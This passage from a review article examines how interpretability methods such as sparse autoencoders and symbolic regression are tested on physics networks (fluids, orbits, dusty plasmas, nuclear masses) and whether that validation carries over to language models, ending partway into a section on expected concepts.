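The third simulation has the same viscosity as the one with the clearest patterns, so the same equation governs the fluid's motion in both. Their equations otherwise differ only in how quickly a dye spreads through the fluid. The dye doesn't affect the motion, so this difference alone should not make features that represented enstrophy incoherent. The features may have been responding to how the dye looked, although different starting conditions could also explain the change.

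Rosenfeld and Sonnewald do not conclude that Walrus lacks physical representations. The patterns could dissolve because Walrus blurs the flow, because it spreads the information over many weakly active features, or because the autoencoder, the choice of layer or the ranking method is at fault. They also found errors in the model's predictions, such as too much energy in small structures, but could not establish how these errors relate to particular features. They made no interventions, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations.

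Their findings are compatible with those of Fear and colleagues, who used labels to construct a direction for one chosen contrast by averaging over flows with and without vortices. An autoencoder's training does not require it to devote a single feature to that contrast. The two studies also examined different layers. Walrus may therefore have a direction near its output that changes vortices, even if no feature in the middle of the model represents them.

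### Why fields are harder to name than concepts

A word or an object usually has a boundary, and people already have a name for it. Fear and colleagues point out that text already contains human concepts, while numerical physics data contain only the consequences of underlying rules. Physicists disagree about where a structure in a flow begins and ends. MacMillan and Ouellette mention definitions based on which parts of a fluid move together, how compactly a pattern can be described, and how predictable it is.

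Physical laws also make different quantities hard to tell apart. The heat equation used in *PhysSAE* is

∂u/∂t = ∂²u/∂x²,

so the rate at which the temperature u changes always equals its curvature. The paper lists these as separate quantities and describes features that specialise in each, but no correlation with the true solution can separate them. If the temperature profile is a sine wave, u = e^(−π²t) sin(πx), the curvature is also −π² times the temperature itself. One feature would then match all three quantities equally well.

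Features that are usually zero and never negative also represent some quantities poorly. A quantity that can be positive or negative needs at least two features, one for each sign. In *PhysSAE*, using a pair of opposite features instead of one raised the average share of variation explained from 42% to 51%. A regular oscillation also needs two features, because one can't specify both its amplitude and its place in the cycle.

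A continuous quantity may be spread over many features. In the neutrino model, 194 features weakened as the share of flagged pulses rose and 135 strengthened, but only a few were specific enough to validate. Brighter events also tended to be cleaner, so the researchers named their best feature "bright-clean". A linear probe, which combines all 256 numbers, could predict the direction error well even though no single feature could. Failing to find a feature for a quantity therefore doesn't show that the model lacks that quantity.

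### Comparing what is readable with what is used

The table compares the evidence for each quantity.

| Model and quantity | Intervention | Did the model use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Equation-solving networks, known properties of the solution | Last hidden layer | The features affect the output, but it is unclear which quantity they represent |
| Neutrino model's direction head, event quality | Its only input | Almost certainly not |
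| Neutrino model's uncertainty head, event quality | Its only input | Yes |
| Walrus, vortices | Last block | The direction changes the output, perhaps only cosmetically |
| Walrus, enstrophy | None | Unknown |
| MeshGraphNet, timing of vortices | Last activations before the decoder | The output depends on the features, but the correction is partial |
| GraphCast, cyclones | Layer 8 of 16 | Probably, though the feature may be more general |
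| GraphCast, sea ice | None | Unknown |

The location of an intervention affects what it can show. A change to the last layer only tests how the model converts its final activations into an output, and by then the model may have finished the calculation researchers want to understand. A change halfway through GraphCast has to pass through eight more layers, so a physically consistent result is better evidence that those layers use the feature in a physically meaningful way.

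Researchers could also test Walrus quantitatively, as the LAWFUL study did when it compared the size of its network's response with the size the Doppler law required. In a fluid at rest, the squared width of a spot of dye grows in proportion to the diffusivity and the elapsed time. If the diffusion direction represents diffusivity, pushing the activations along it should change how fast the squared width grows, while keeping that growth linear in time. A cosmetic blur would widen the spot immediately and would not need to follow that law.

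## From network features to new formula terms

When researchers match a network's component to the pairing term, or a feature to tropical cyclones, they are identifying something already known. A network might also have learned something that nobody has written down. To find it, researchers need to turn part of the network into a formula without choosing the formula in advance. They mostly use symbolic regression, and usually test it on a known law before applying it to an unknown one.

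### How symbolic regression works

A typical symbolic regression program starts with random formulas built from the input variables, constants and operators such as + and √. It measures how well each formula fits the data and discards the worst. It then makes new candidates by mutating the survivors, for example by replacing L with √L, or by swapping parts between two of them. After many rounds the formulas usually fit much better, but the program may not have found the best one.

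*Celestial Machine Learning* (2023) describes programs that only fit coefficients to a fixed list of terms. These programs can identify which terms on the list matter, but they can't add new ones. The paper itself applies symbolic regression to the orbit of Mars with AI Feynman, a program that uses a neural network to test the unknown formula for properties such as symmetry, then uses those properties to break the search into simpler ones.

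A longer formula can usually fit the data more closely, so the program has to balance error against length. In an invented example, a researcher times pendulums 0.5 to 2 metres long with a typical error of 0.01 seconds, and the search returns four formulas for the period.

| Formula | Symbols | Typical error (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.21 | 1 | 0.402 |
| 2.006√L | 4 | 0.010 |
| 1.05 + 0.92L | 5 | 0.035 |
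| 2.006√L + 0.002 sin(9L) | 11 | 0.0099 |

The straight line is longer and less accurate than the square root, so the program can drop it. The last formula has the smallest error, but only because the sine fits some of the timing errors. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, describe how a program called PySR chooses between formulas. PySR divides each formula's gain in accuracy over the next shorter one by the number of symbols added. Here the square root gains 0.13 seconds per symbol and the sine about 0.00001, so PySR picks the square root. Other ways of counting symbols or measuring accuracy could lead to a different choice, and the researchers don't claim that PySR finds a uniquely correct equation.

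### Fitting the parts of a network

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez et al., 2020) gives an example in which the output depends on 100 vectors of five numbers each. A function g converts each vector to a number, and a second function f converts the sum of these numbers to the output. If there are a billion candidates for each function, a direct search has to consider 10¹⁸ combinations. If researchers first train a network with separate parts for f and g, they can fit a formula to each part separately and consider only two billion candidates. At a million formulas per second, the direct search would take about 30,000 years, and fitting the parts separately would take about half an hour.

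The saving depends on giving the network the right structure. Cranmer and colleagues used graph networks, which suit systems of interacting particles. For each pair of particles, one part of the network computes a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages that each particle receives, and another part converts the sum into the particle's acceleration. Similarly, in Newtonian mechanics, a force acts between each pair of particles, and a particle's acceleration is the sum of the forces on it divided by its mass. The messages could therefore correspond to forces.

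To test this, the researchers simulated particles under known force laws and trained networks to predict the accelerations. They took the message components that varied most and fitted each as a linear combination of the true force components. They allowed combinations because the rest of the network can undo the mixing. The table gives the R² of this fit for particles moving in two dimensions.

| Force | 100 components | Two components | 100 components, with a penalty on their size |
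|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/r | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Proportional to 1/r² | 0.004 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Springs | 0.032 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges | 0.016 | 0.947 | 0.004 |

With 100 unrestricted components, the messages must still carry the forces in some form, because the network predicts accelerations from them. But the forces are evidently spread over many components, so a formula fitted to a single component would mean little. Limiting the messages to two components, or penalising large components, usually made the forces readable. The penalty failed completely for electric charges, so it isn't a reliable way to make a network interpretable, even when the network has the right structure.

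Symbolic regression on the leading message component then recovered correct force laws, though not for every system. The researchers replaced parts of the network with the formulas that described them, then refitted the constants to the original data because small errors in the separate fits would otherwise accumulate.

### From a known law to an unknown one

After recovering known laws, Cranmer and colleagues applied the method to a simulation of dark matter, which collects in clumps called halos. They trained the network to predict a halo's overdensity (how far the density there exceeds the average) from the masses, positions and velocities of nearby halos. Nobody knew an exact formula for this. They extracted a new formula from the network and report that it predicted unfamiliar data better than the network did.

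The formula's good performance on unfamiliar data is evidence that it describes something general. The earlier successes provide less support, because the dark matter problem differs from the earlier ones in ways the researchers list. The dark matter data are static, the halos are summaries of a grid of densities rather than particles, and nobody knows how many components a message should have. Recovering inverse-square forces from simulated particles gives some idea of how often the method detects short laws between pairs, but little idea of how often it produces a wrong formula when no short law exists. Another group could test the dark matter formula on a simulation with different code and cosmological assumptions.

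Lemos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the 2020 study, tested the method again but did not test the dark matter formula. They used the positions of 31 bodies in the solar system (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained a graph network on the first 30 years, about one orbit of Saturn. The network learned the force along with a number for each body that served as its mass, with the Sun's fixed at 1.

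The researchers fitted formulas to 500 of the network's force predictions, and the best one was Newton's law of gravitation. They then replaced the network's force function with this formula and estimated the masses again, and the new estimates were very close to the known values. Simulations with the formula were much more accurate than simulations with the network.

The network's design already included parts of Newton's laws. It computed forces only between pairs of bodies, divided the total force on each body by its mass, as in the second law, and made the two forces in each pair equal and opposite, as in the third. The search also received the distance between the bodies as an input. The same type of search returned wrong force laws when applied to the orbit transformer of Vafa and colleagues, which had none of this structure.

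The data also already contain the law of gravitation. They come from NASA's HORIZONS system, which provides positions calculated with a gravitational model fitted to observations, not the raw observations themselves. The study still shows that the method works when the masses are unknown, some bodies are missing and the forces vary over many orders of magnitude.

Lemos and colleagues regard the result as validation that their method can discover unknown laws. They also stress that no method can discover a theory without some assumptions. Researchers could choose assumptions they knew were correct for gravity, but they would have to guess them for an unknown force, and a wrong guess could exclude the true law from the search.

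### Forces between dust particles

Physicists know that one of these assumptions, Newton's third law, fails in a dusty plasma, a gas of ions and electrons with charged dust particles floating in it. The dust particles act on one another partly through the surrounding gas, so the force of particle A on particle B needn't be equal and opposite to the force of B on A. A network with the third law built in, like the one for the solar system, could not represent such forces.

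In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas* (2023; published in PNAS in 2025), Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues used measured tracks of dust particles to train a network without that restriction. The network's structure accounts for the system's symmetries and allows every particle to be different. According to the group's conference abstract *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, the network explains more than 99% of the variation in the data and yields each particle's mass and charge.

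The charges depart from the usual theory of how dust becomes charged, which implies that every particle at the same position reaches the same electric potential, whatever its size. A sphere's charge at a given potential is proportional to its radius, and its mass to the cube of its radius, so the charge should be proportional to the mass to the power 1/3. Yu, Burton and colleagues report a power of 0.74 in *Infer force laws in many-body dusty plasma systems*. Doubling the mass would then multiply the charge by 1.67, rather than the 1.26 that the theory predicts.

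The group's main check was to infer each particle's mass in two independent ways, and the results agreed very well. This makes a gross error in the masses unlikely, but both estimates come from the same tracks and the same model. Yu and colleagues also found that the model fails when the force on a particle depends on several others jointly instead of being a sum of pairwise forces, so other researchers know not to trust the inferred charges in those cases.

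It isn't clear that anyone outside the group has repeated the measurement. Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026) reports that the paper won an annual PNAS prize, but a prize isn't a test of the result. *Nonreciprocal interactions drive intermittent melting of Coulomb clusters* (2026) and *Sparse identification of effective microparticle interaction potential in dusty plasma* (2026) both cite the study. The second uses simulated data, which can test a method of inferring forces but can't confirm how real dust becomes charged. Another laboratory could confirm that by measuring the charges of particles of known size without using the network.

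### A formula from the nuclear network

In nuclear physics, Kitouni and colleagues tried to get new terms from the network whose late-layer components they had compared with the liquid-drop formula. They used PySR to write each component as a function of Z and N, then added the results with weights fitted to the measured binding energies. Two components were enough for most of the prediction:

E_B = a₁(−0.09 + 10⁻⁶Z²)[A + 2.5 sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z)] + a₂ · 0.97^N + b

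Here a₁ is about −88,063, a₂ about −171,332 and b about 95,815, all in kiloelectronvolts (keV). The formula's RMS error was around 4,600 keV, compared with 8,000 keV for the liquid-drop formula on the same nuclei. Searching for a formula directly in the data gave considerably worse results with the same number of adjustable constants.

The improvement over the liquid-drop formula is weak evidence of new physics because the baseline is so poor. Richardson and colleagues report an error of about 3,000 keV for the liquid-drop formula on 2,325 well-measured nuclei with at least 12 protons and 12 neutrons. That figure isn't directly comparable with the baseline's error because the sets of nuclei differ. Light nuclei are hard to fit, and Kitouni and colleagues may have used standard coefficients instead of fitting them to the same data. Still, a well-fitted liquid-drop formula might beat the new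 one, and it has only five coefficients, compared with nine independent constants in the new formula.

The terms are also hard to interpret, as the researchers acknowledge. The product of a₁ and −0.09 is about 7.9 MeV, close to the typical binding energy per particle. The sine looks strange but may represent a known effect. For a fixed A, it reaches its maximum at Z = 4 + 0.39A, which is about 26 for A = 56 and 51 for A = 120. Iron and tin, with 26 and 50 protons, have very stable nuclei at these sizes. Near the maximum for A = 120, the predicted energy falls by roughly 1 MeV times the square of the distance in Z. The asymmetry and Coulomb terms of the liquid-drop formula together give a similar fall, with a coefficient of about 0.9 MeV. The sine therefore seems to reproduce much of the effect of the asymmetry term, but someone who didn't know the liquid-drop formula would have had little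 chance of recognising this.

The 0.97^N term has no obvious physical meaning, and the formula fails for the lightest nuclei. It gives helium-4 a binding energy of about −26 MeV, which would mean the nucleus could not hold together. The measured value is +28 MeV.

The comparison with direct regression is more encouraging, because it suggests the network divided the problem into parts that are easier to fit, as in the example by Cranmer and colleagues. But it depends on how long each search runs and which operators it can use, and Kitouni and colleagues caution that the result could differ with other data, networks or programs.

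### A pattern from 1969

Richardson and colleagues found something more useful without symbolic regression. It is Jaffe factorisation, the approximate split of their network's smaller late-layer components into a function of Z plus a function of N. Together, these components supply a correction to the smooth part of the binding energy:

E_correction ≈ F_Z(Z) + F_N(N)

Despite the name, the functions are added, not multiplied. When the researchers fitted the sum of all the smaller components in this form, the typical error was only around 0.1 MeV.

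The pattern follows from a simple picture of the nucleus. Protons fill one set of energy levels and neutrons fill another. Within a small region of the chart of nuclei, the levels hardly change from one nucleus to the next. If pᵢ is the energy contributed by the i-th proton and nⱼ the energy contributed by the j-th neutron, then

E_B(Z, N) ≈ (p₁ + … + p_Z) + (n₁ + … + n_N).

The first bracket depends only on Z and the second only on N. Adding a proton therefore changes the energy by the same amount in every nearby nucleus, whatever its number of neutrons. This is only approximately true, because each extra proton also shifts the neutrons' levels slightly, and these shifts add up as more protons are added.

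Physicists had used the same picture in the 1960s to explain the Garvey–Kelson relations, which are combinations of six binding energies that nearly cancel. For nuclei with more neutrons than protons, one of them is

E(Z−2, N+2) − E(Z−1, N+2) − E(Z−2, N+1) + E(Z−1, N) + E(Z, N+1) − E(Z, N) ≈ 0.

Each proton number Z appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does each neutron number N. If the energy is a function of Z plus a function of N, all the terms cancel.

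In 1969, Garvey, Jaffe and three co-authors published the split into two functions. The relevant part came from a paper Jaffe had written as an undergraduate at Princeton. Physicists then seem to have largely forgotten the split. Richardson and colleagues thank Jaffe for pointing them to the earlier work and describe their own result as a rediscovery.

A rediscovery is good evidence that an interpreted network can lead researchers to a correct pattern they had not built in. It is weaker evidence that the method can find patterns physicists could not find otherwise, since an undergraduate had found this one without a network. Researchers also had to notice that the maps of the network's components split in this way, connect the split to energy levels and devise a test. Their choice of Z and N as inputs helped, because the same pattern would have been much harder to see with A and Z − N.

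The network's design could also have produced some of the pattern. The network joins the embeddings of Z and N into one list, and shortcuts carry this list past the nonlinear layers, so one of the easiest outputs for it to produce is a function of Z plus a function of N. Richardson and colleagues say that such models are good at discovering solutions of this kind. Training the same network on artificial energies that can't be written as such a sum would show how strong this tendency is, but the researchers had a more direct check that doesn't involve a network.

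### Testing the pattern on neighbouring nuclei

The check starts from the conventional mass model WS4. To improve WS4's prediction for one nucleus, a physicist can subtract the model's average error for neighbouring nuclei. If the errors are the sum of a function of Z and a function of N, the most helpful neighbours should be those with the same Z or the same N, rather than simply the closest ones, as one would otherwise expect.

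Richardson and colleagues compared several sets of neighbours, always leaving out the measured mass of the nucleus they were predicting. Closer neighbours had more weight.

| Neighbours used for the correction | RMS error (keV) |
|---|---|
| None | 279 |
| All eight adjacent nuclei | 207 |
| The four with the same Z or N | 175 |
| The four diagonal ones | 277 |
| Same Z or N, two steps away | 186 |
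| Same Z or N, one and two steps away | 160 |

Correcting with diagonal neighbours gave almost no improvement. Correcting with nuclei two steps away in a straight line removed a third of the error, even though these are further from the target. A correction based only on distance would not produce this result, so the pattern is a property of the nuclei (or at least of WS4's errors) and not just of the network.

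A short calculation explains the difference. Suppose WS4's error is exactly p(Z) + q(N), and let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of p and q at the adjacent values of Z and N. The four neighbours with the same Z or N have an average error of ½[p(Z) + p̄ + q(N) + q̄]. Subtracting this from the nucleus's own error leaves ½[p(Z) − p̄] + ½[q(N) − q̄]. The diagonal neighbours have an average error of p̄ + q̄, and subtracting that instead leaves twice as much.

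The measured errors are 277 and 175 keV, a ratio of about 1.6 instead of 2, so the split is only approximate. An extra error of about 110 keV that varies independently from nucleus to nucleus would explain the difference.

The best version of the correction uses all the measured nuclei within two steps of the target, including the diagonal ones. The researchers fit a separate correction for each of the five values of Z and five values of N in this block, then add the two for the target's Z and N. The diagonal nuclei now help because they make the corrections for neighbouring values of Z and N more accurate. This small linear fit reduced the error of WS4, a conventional model, to 115 keV, lower than the 130 keV of the 2023 network on the same nuclei.

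The improvement over the older relations depends on how many of a nucleus's 24 possible neighbours have measured masses. When at least 20 do, correcting WS4 with the Garvey–Kelson relations gives an error of 93 keV, and the new method gives 94 keV. When ten or fewer do, the errors are 293 and 207 keV respectively. The new method therefore helps most at the edge of the known chart, where physicists most need predictions.

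### Terms that can replace each other

A good fit with a new term doesn't show that the data require that term. Richardson and colleagues also built a complete formula from smooth terms like those of the liquid drop, extra terms near four nuclei with magic numbers of both protons and neutrons, and 249 constants, one for each value of Z (F_Z) and N (F_N). The formula has an error of 0.37 MeV, but its constants can completely replace the volume term. Because A = Z + N, a researcher can set the volume coefficient to zero, add 15.8Z to F_Z and 15.8N to F_N, and get the same prediction for every nucleus. This is degeneracy, in which different combinations of terms give the same predictions.

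The pairing term is nearly degenerate with the constants too. Its sign equals [(−1)^Z + (−1)^N]/2, which is again a function of Z plus a function of N, and only the term's slow decrease with A prevents an exact match. To get a unique answer, the researchers penalised large constants and held the other coefficients near chosen values. This choice keeps the volume term in their formula, which is sensible because the term has a clear physical explanation, but measurements of nuclear masses cannot prove the choice right.

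Two terms can also be nearly degenerate because they look alike for the nuclei physicists have measured. Richardson and colleagues give this as one reason physicists have not agreed on a better short formula. They say tripling the number of parameters in the basic liquid-drop formula only halves its error.

The symmetry-based network in *Bridging Ab Initio Symmetries and Global Nuclear Masses with Interpretable Neural Networks* illustrates the problem. The most important of the five quantities in its formula comes from a symmetry called SU(4), which treats protons and neutrons with either spin as four states of one particle. For the states that the researchers use, with T = |N − Z|/2, it is

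C₂ ≈ 2.00T² + 7.97T + 3.20.

This fits almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.99998. The T² part has the same form as the numerator of the asymmetry term, and the T part the same form as the Wigner term, which physicists have used for decades. The paper notes that adding C₂ to the liquid-drop formula is equivalent to adding the Wigner energy. The importance of C₂ is therefore consistent with the symmetry, but equally consistent with a formula that contains the two older terms and doesn't involve SU(4).

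Lu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Theory and Data*, trained a small network to predict WS4's errors from Z, N, a pairing quantity and a shell quantity. The network reduced the error from 0.286 to 0.205 MeV on nuclei outside its training data. The 0.16 MeV in the paper's summary is close to the error on the training data. Z mattered most and N least by the researchers' measure of importance, and they suggest WS4's Coulomb term may be at fault.

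That suggestion is reasonable, but the ranking only weakly supports it. The pairing and shell quantities are calculated from Z and N, so the network could use them in place of N and make N look unimportant, as the researchers recognise. They could test their idea by changing WS4's Coulomb term, refitting the model and checking whether Z becomes less important. They also think that symbolic regression on such networks is so far largely limited to rediscovering simple laws, and that discovering new ones in complex systems is still a distant goal.

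### Masses measured later

Since several formulas can fit the known masses equally well, the best test is to predict masses that nobody has yet measured. The evaluation of the symmetry-based network comes closest to this test. The network was trained on data from the 2016 mass table and had an error of 0.412 MeV on 71 nuclei that first appeared in the 2020 table. On the same nuclei, two established models had errors of 0.56 and 0.78 MeV, and the liquid-drop formula had an error of 3.14 MeV.

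The test is less demanding than it sounds, because the new nuclei are only one or two neutrons away from nuclei in the training data. The developers therefore also trained the network on a fifth of the older table, and its error on the same 71 nuclei rose to 0.774 MeV. An ordinary network with the same five inputs had an error of 1.751 MeV. This is good evidence that the equation's form helps prediction, but it can't separate C₂ from the older terms that C₂ resembles.

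The network also produced a possibly new result for elements with about 8 to 20 protons. The contribution of C₂ rises above 10% of the binding energy near the neutron dripline, the limit beyond which a nucleus can't hold any more neutrons. The paper interprets this as a possible sign that the SU(4) symmetry, which is broken in most heavier nuclei, becomes more accurate there. It calls the idea a "network-generated hypothesis" and leaves a firmer interpretation to future work.

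The developers trained the network 30 times with different starting weights and activation functions. The same two quantities contributed most in every run, but the size of the contributions varied more between runs near the dripline. The developers also added 50 nuclei to the training data, with masses from an older model instead of experiment, to keep the network from making absurd predictions far from the data. These nuclei were spread up to 40 neutrons beyond the last measured isotopes. The rise in C₂ might partly reflect the older model, and repeated training doesn't rule this out. Training without the 50 nuclei, or with values from a different model, would help show whether it does.

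New masses near the dripline would test the network's predictions but might not show whether the interpretation is right, because adjusting the Wigner and asymmetry terms could probably account for the same change. The symmetry also predicts how certain nuclear transitions behave, in which a particle's spin flips and a neutron turns into a proton. Physicists have already used these predictions to judge how well the symmetry holds in heavy nuclei, and similar data for light, neutron-rich nuclei would provide a test that doesn't depend on the mass formula.

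Physicists already have a precise prediction to test for Jaffe factorisation. Newly measured nuclei usually have few measured neighbours, so the error should be closer to the 207 keV at the edge of the chart than to the overall 115 keV. Before the next mass table appears, researchers could publish predictions for it, along with a second set that uses only diagonal neighbours. If the pattern holds beyond the known nuclei, the predictions that use neighbours with the same Z or N should again be clearly better.

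## Whether success in physics carries over to language models

If a method recovers a force law or the nuclear pairing term from a physics network, researchers seem to have more reason to trust it on a language model, where nobody knows the correct interpretation in advance. This assumes the method makes mistakes about equally often on both kinds of network. If its false-positive rate is higher on language models, a match there is weaker evidence, and a researcher who relied on the physics test will be overconfident.

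One argument that success in physics carries over to language models comes from Jonas and Kording's work on the microprocessor. If a method gives wrong results on a system whose workings are known, it will probably also give wrong results on systems whose workings are unknown, where nobody could detect the error. Some structures also recur across networks. Small networks that add numbers modulo a prime place the numbers on circles, the nuclear network arranges its embeddings in a helix, and language models contain similar structures.

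Physics networks usually deal with a few smoothly varying quantities, while a language model has to handle almost any subject. There is also no agreed list of the concepts a language model should contain. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, discuss a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million features that Anthropic trained on one of its models. Anthropic's researchers believed that this was orders of magnitude short of a complete set of features, but they didn't define precisely what a complete set would be. A language model may also use concepts that no human theory contains. Those concepts would matter most, and a method that had recovered only textbook quantities would be untested on them.

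A method that fails on a physics model may still work on a language model. A sparse autoencoder uses features that are usually zero and never negative. Such features suit a word, which is either present or absent, but not a wave, which swings between positive and negative values. Poor results on a fluid model are therefore weak evidence about how well sparse autoencoders work on text.

### How language models represent numbers

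Addition is one of the few language-model tasks for which researchers already had a detailed theory from smaller networks. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add whole numbers from 0 to 99. Both had worked on the study of springs, and they used a similar causal test here.

They found that the activation for a number a is approximately a combination of nine functions:

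a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

The first function puts the numbers along a line, and each pair puts them around a circle. For example, 37 has the same position as 7 and 97 on the circle with T = 10, so the position on this circle gives the last digit. The researchers call the whole arrangement a generalised helix. They chose the periods partly from peaks in the activations' frequency spectrum and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

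To test whether the models use the helix, they ran a model on a problem such as 52 + 25 and replaced the activation for 52 with one calculated from the helix for 37. They measured how much this raised the model's score for 62, the answer to 37 + 25. The table shows results for GPT-J, the model they studied most closely. It compares the helix with the actual activation for 37 and with two other nine-part descriptions. The values are for the layer where each description works best.

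| Task | Actual activation | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the actual activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, which shows that the flexibility of nine functions isn't enough to produce this result. Removing the helix from the activations hurt performance about as much as removing the activations entirely. But for multiplication and division, the helix did worse than the principal components, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

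Kantamneni and Tegmark then traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the text. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b, and later ones turn it into an answer. The researchers identify this as the clock algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in a one-layer network.

There is strong evidence that a helix represents the sum, but weaker evidence that the model uses the clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the identity for cos(a + b) to combine angles, but they could not isolate that step. They also cite work showing that networks using the pizza algorithm can end up with a circular representation of the sum, so finding one doesn't show which algorithm produced it.

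### Periodic patterns without usable structure

A frequency spectrum alone would have been poor evidence for the helix. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model tested and in older word embeddings. The same peaks appear in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, with no network involved.

The researchers trained several networks of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, then tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's remainder from its embedding. For period 10, the remainder is the number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, probes on a transformer scored 96 for period 2 and 85 for period 10. Probes on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one token at a time, did no better than guessing, even though the LSTM's peak at period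 10 was larger than the transformer's.

Fu and colleagues explain this with a simple construction. They write each number as n = r + 10m, where r is the last digit and m counts the tens, and set its embedding to the single number Ar + Bm. The size of the peaks at period 10 and its fractions depends only on A. When B is small, numbers with the same last digit stay close together and a probe can separate the ten groups. A large B spreads out each group so that it overlaps with the others, without changing the peaks.

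They also replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random according to how often each number occurs, which removed any information about what the numbers mean. A transformer trained on the altered text still had the spectral peaks, but its probe scores fell to chance. This model is a good null comparison for spectra, much as a random walk is for helices in principal components.

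Fu and colleagues criticise earlier researchers, including Nanda and colleagues, for inferring arithmetic structure from spectra. This criticism applies less to Kantamneni and Tegmark's main evidence, because they replaced activations and measured the effect on the answer. A researcher who used only the first half of their method, finding peaks in the spectra, could have reported a number system in a network that had none.

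*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a mechanism found in small networks carries over to language models in the same form. In small networks trained on modular addition, a single step can produce the sum on a circle of the right size. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Kantamneni and Tegmark studied, also has periodic features, but it uses a different, two-step algorithm for hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, it would first add 8 and 6 in base 10 to get 14, and then convert 14 to February. The study found 28 neurons that contribute to this general addition mechanism.

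The same shape can have different causes. The nuclear helix comes from the asymmetry energy and weight decay, while the circles in language models mostly follow the decimal system.

### Board games

Board games are an intermediate case between physics and language. A network can learn chess or Othello from lists of moves, just as a language model learns from text, but the rules determine which piece is on each square after every move. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used these known positions to score sparse autoencoders in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*.

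The study scored the autoencoders on coverage and reconstruction. Coverage takes the single feature that best identifies each property of the board, such as a white knight on f3, and averages these features' scores over all properties. Reconstruction measures how much of the whole board can be recovered by combining only the features that are almost always right when active. The autoencoders recovered much of the board, but linear probes trained on the board positions did better on both measures.

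Probes can help distinguish information the network lacks from information the autoencoder failed to isolate. Vafa and colleagues' work on Othello suggests that a network can play legal moves without relying on the whole board, so an autoencoder might miss a square because the network doesn't use it. If a probe can read the square, the information is present and the autoencoder has failed to give it a separate feature. Even then, the network may not represent the board square by square. A feature for "the queen is under attack" could be central to how a chess network plays and still score poorly against a list of occupied squares.

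### A benchmark for circuits and concepts

For ordinary language models, researchers know at best some of the answers that an interpretability method should find. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a two-part benchmark that tests methods for finding circuits and methods for finding a chosen concept in the activations. It uses four open models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion.

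Nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so the benchmark scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. Let m be the margin by which a network prefers the correct answer to a particular wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the whole network and ∅ is the network with every component's activation replaced. A circuit that reproduces the whole network's margin has f = 1. The researchers calculate f for circuits of many sizes and average its distance from 1, so a score of 0 is best.

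They also trained one network to contain a known circuit, following Gupta and colleagues, and scored each method by whether it ranked the circuit's connections above the others. The table compares some of the methods on completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave the keys to", where the answer is Anna.

| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 (lower is better) |
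|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Measuring each connection's effect exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Estimating the effect from gradients | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| The same, averaging gradients over several activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learning which connections to remove | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Comparing activations without intervening | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The method that measures effects exactly ranked last on the planted circuit, below random, but first on GPT-2. Screening methods on the planted circuit would therefore have ruled out the best one for GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the method's results may be uneven because it is slow and was therefore run on fewer examples. It also tests one connection at a time, which can misrepresent what happens when many change together.

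Even without that method, the ranking on the planted circuit agrees only loosely with the rankings on the language models. For the benchmark's nine other methods, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.35 between the planted circuit and GPT-2 and 0.58 between the planted circuit and Qwen, compared with 0.89 between GPT-2 and Qwen. Part of the difference must come from the scoring, since finding the right connections is a different test from reproducing behaviour. Results also differ between planted networks. In Gupta and colleagues' own comparison, the simple gradient estimate did poorly and a method based on exact interventions did well.

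Results can also vary between language models on the same task. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used this benchmark. One entry, which follows whole paths from input to output, scored 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen for this kind of sentence. No entry was best throughout. One team did particularly well at matching the full model's behaviour, and another at finding components that help the model answer correctly. If a method's success doesn't reliably carry over between GPT-2 and Qwen, there is little reason to expect it to carry over from a network trained on orbits to a language model.

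### Concepts the researchers expected

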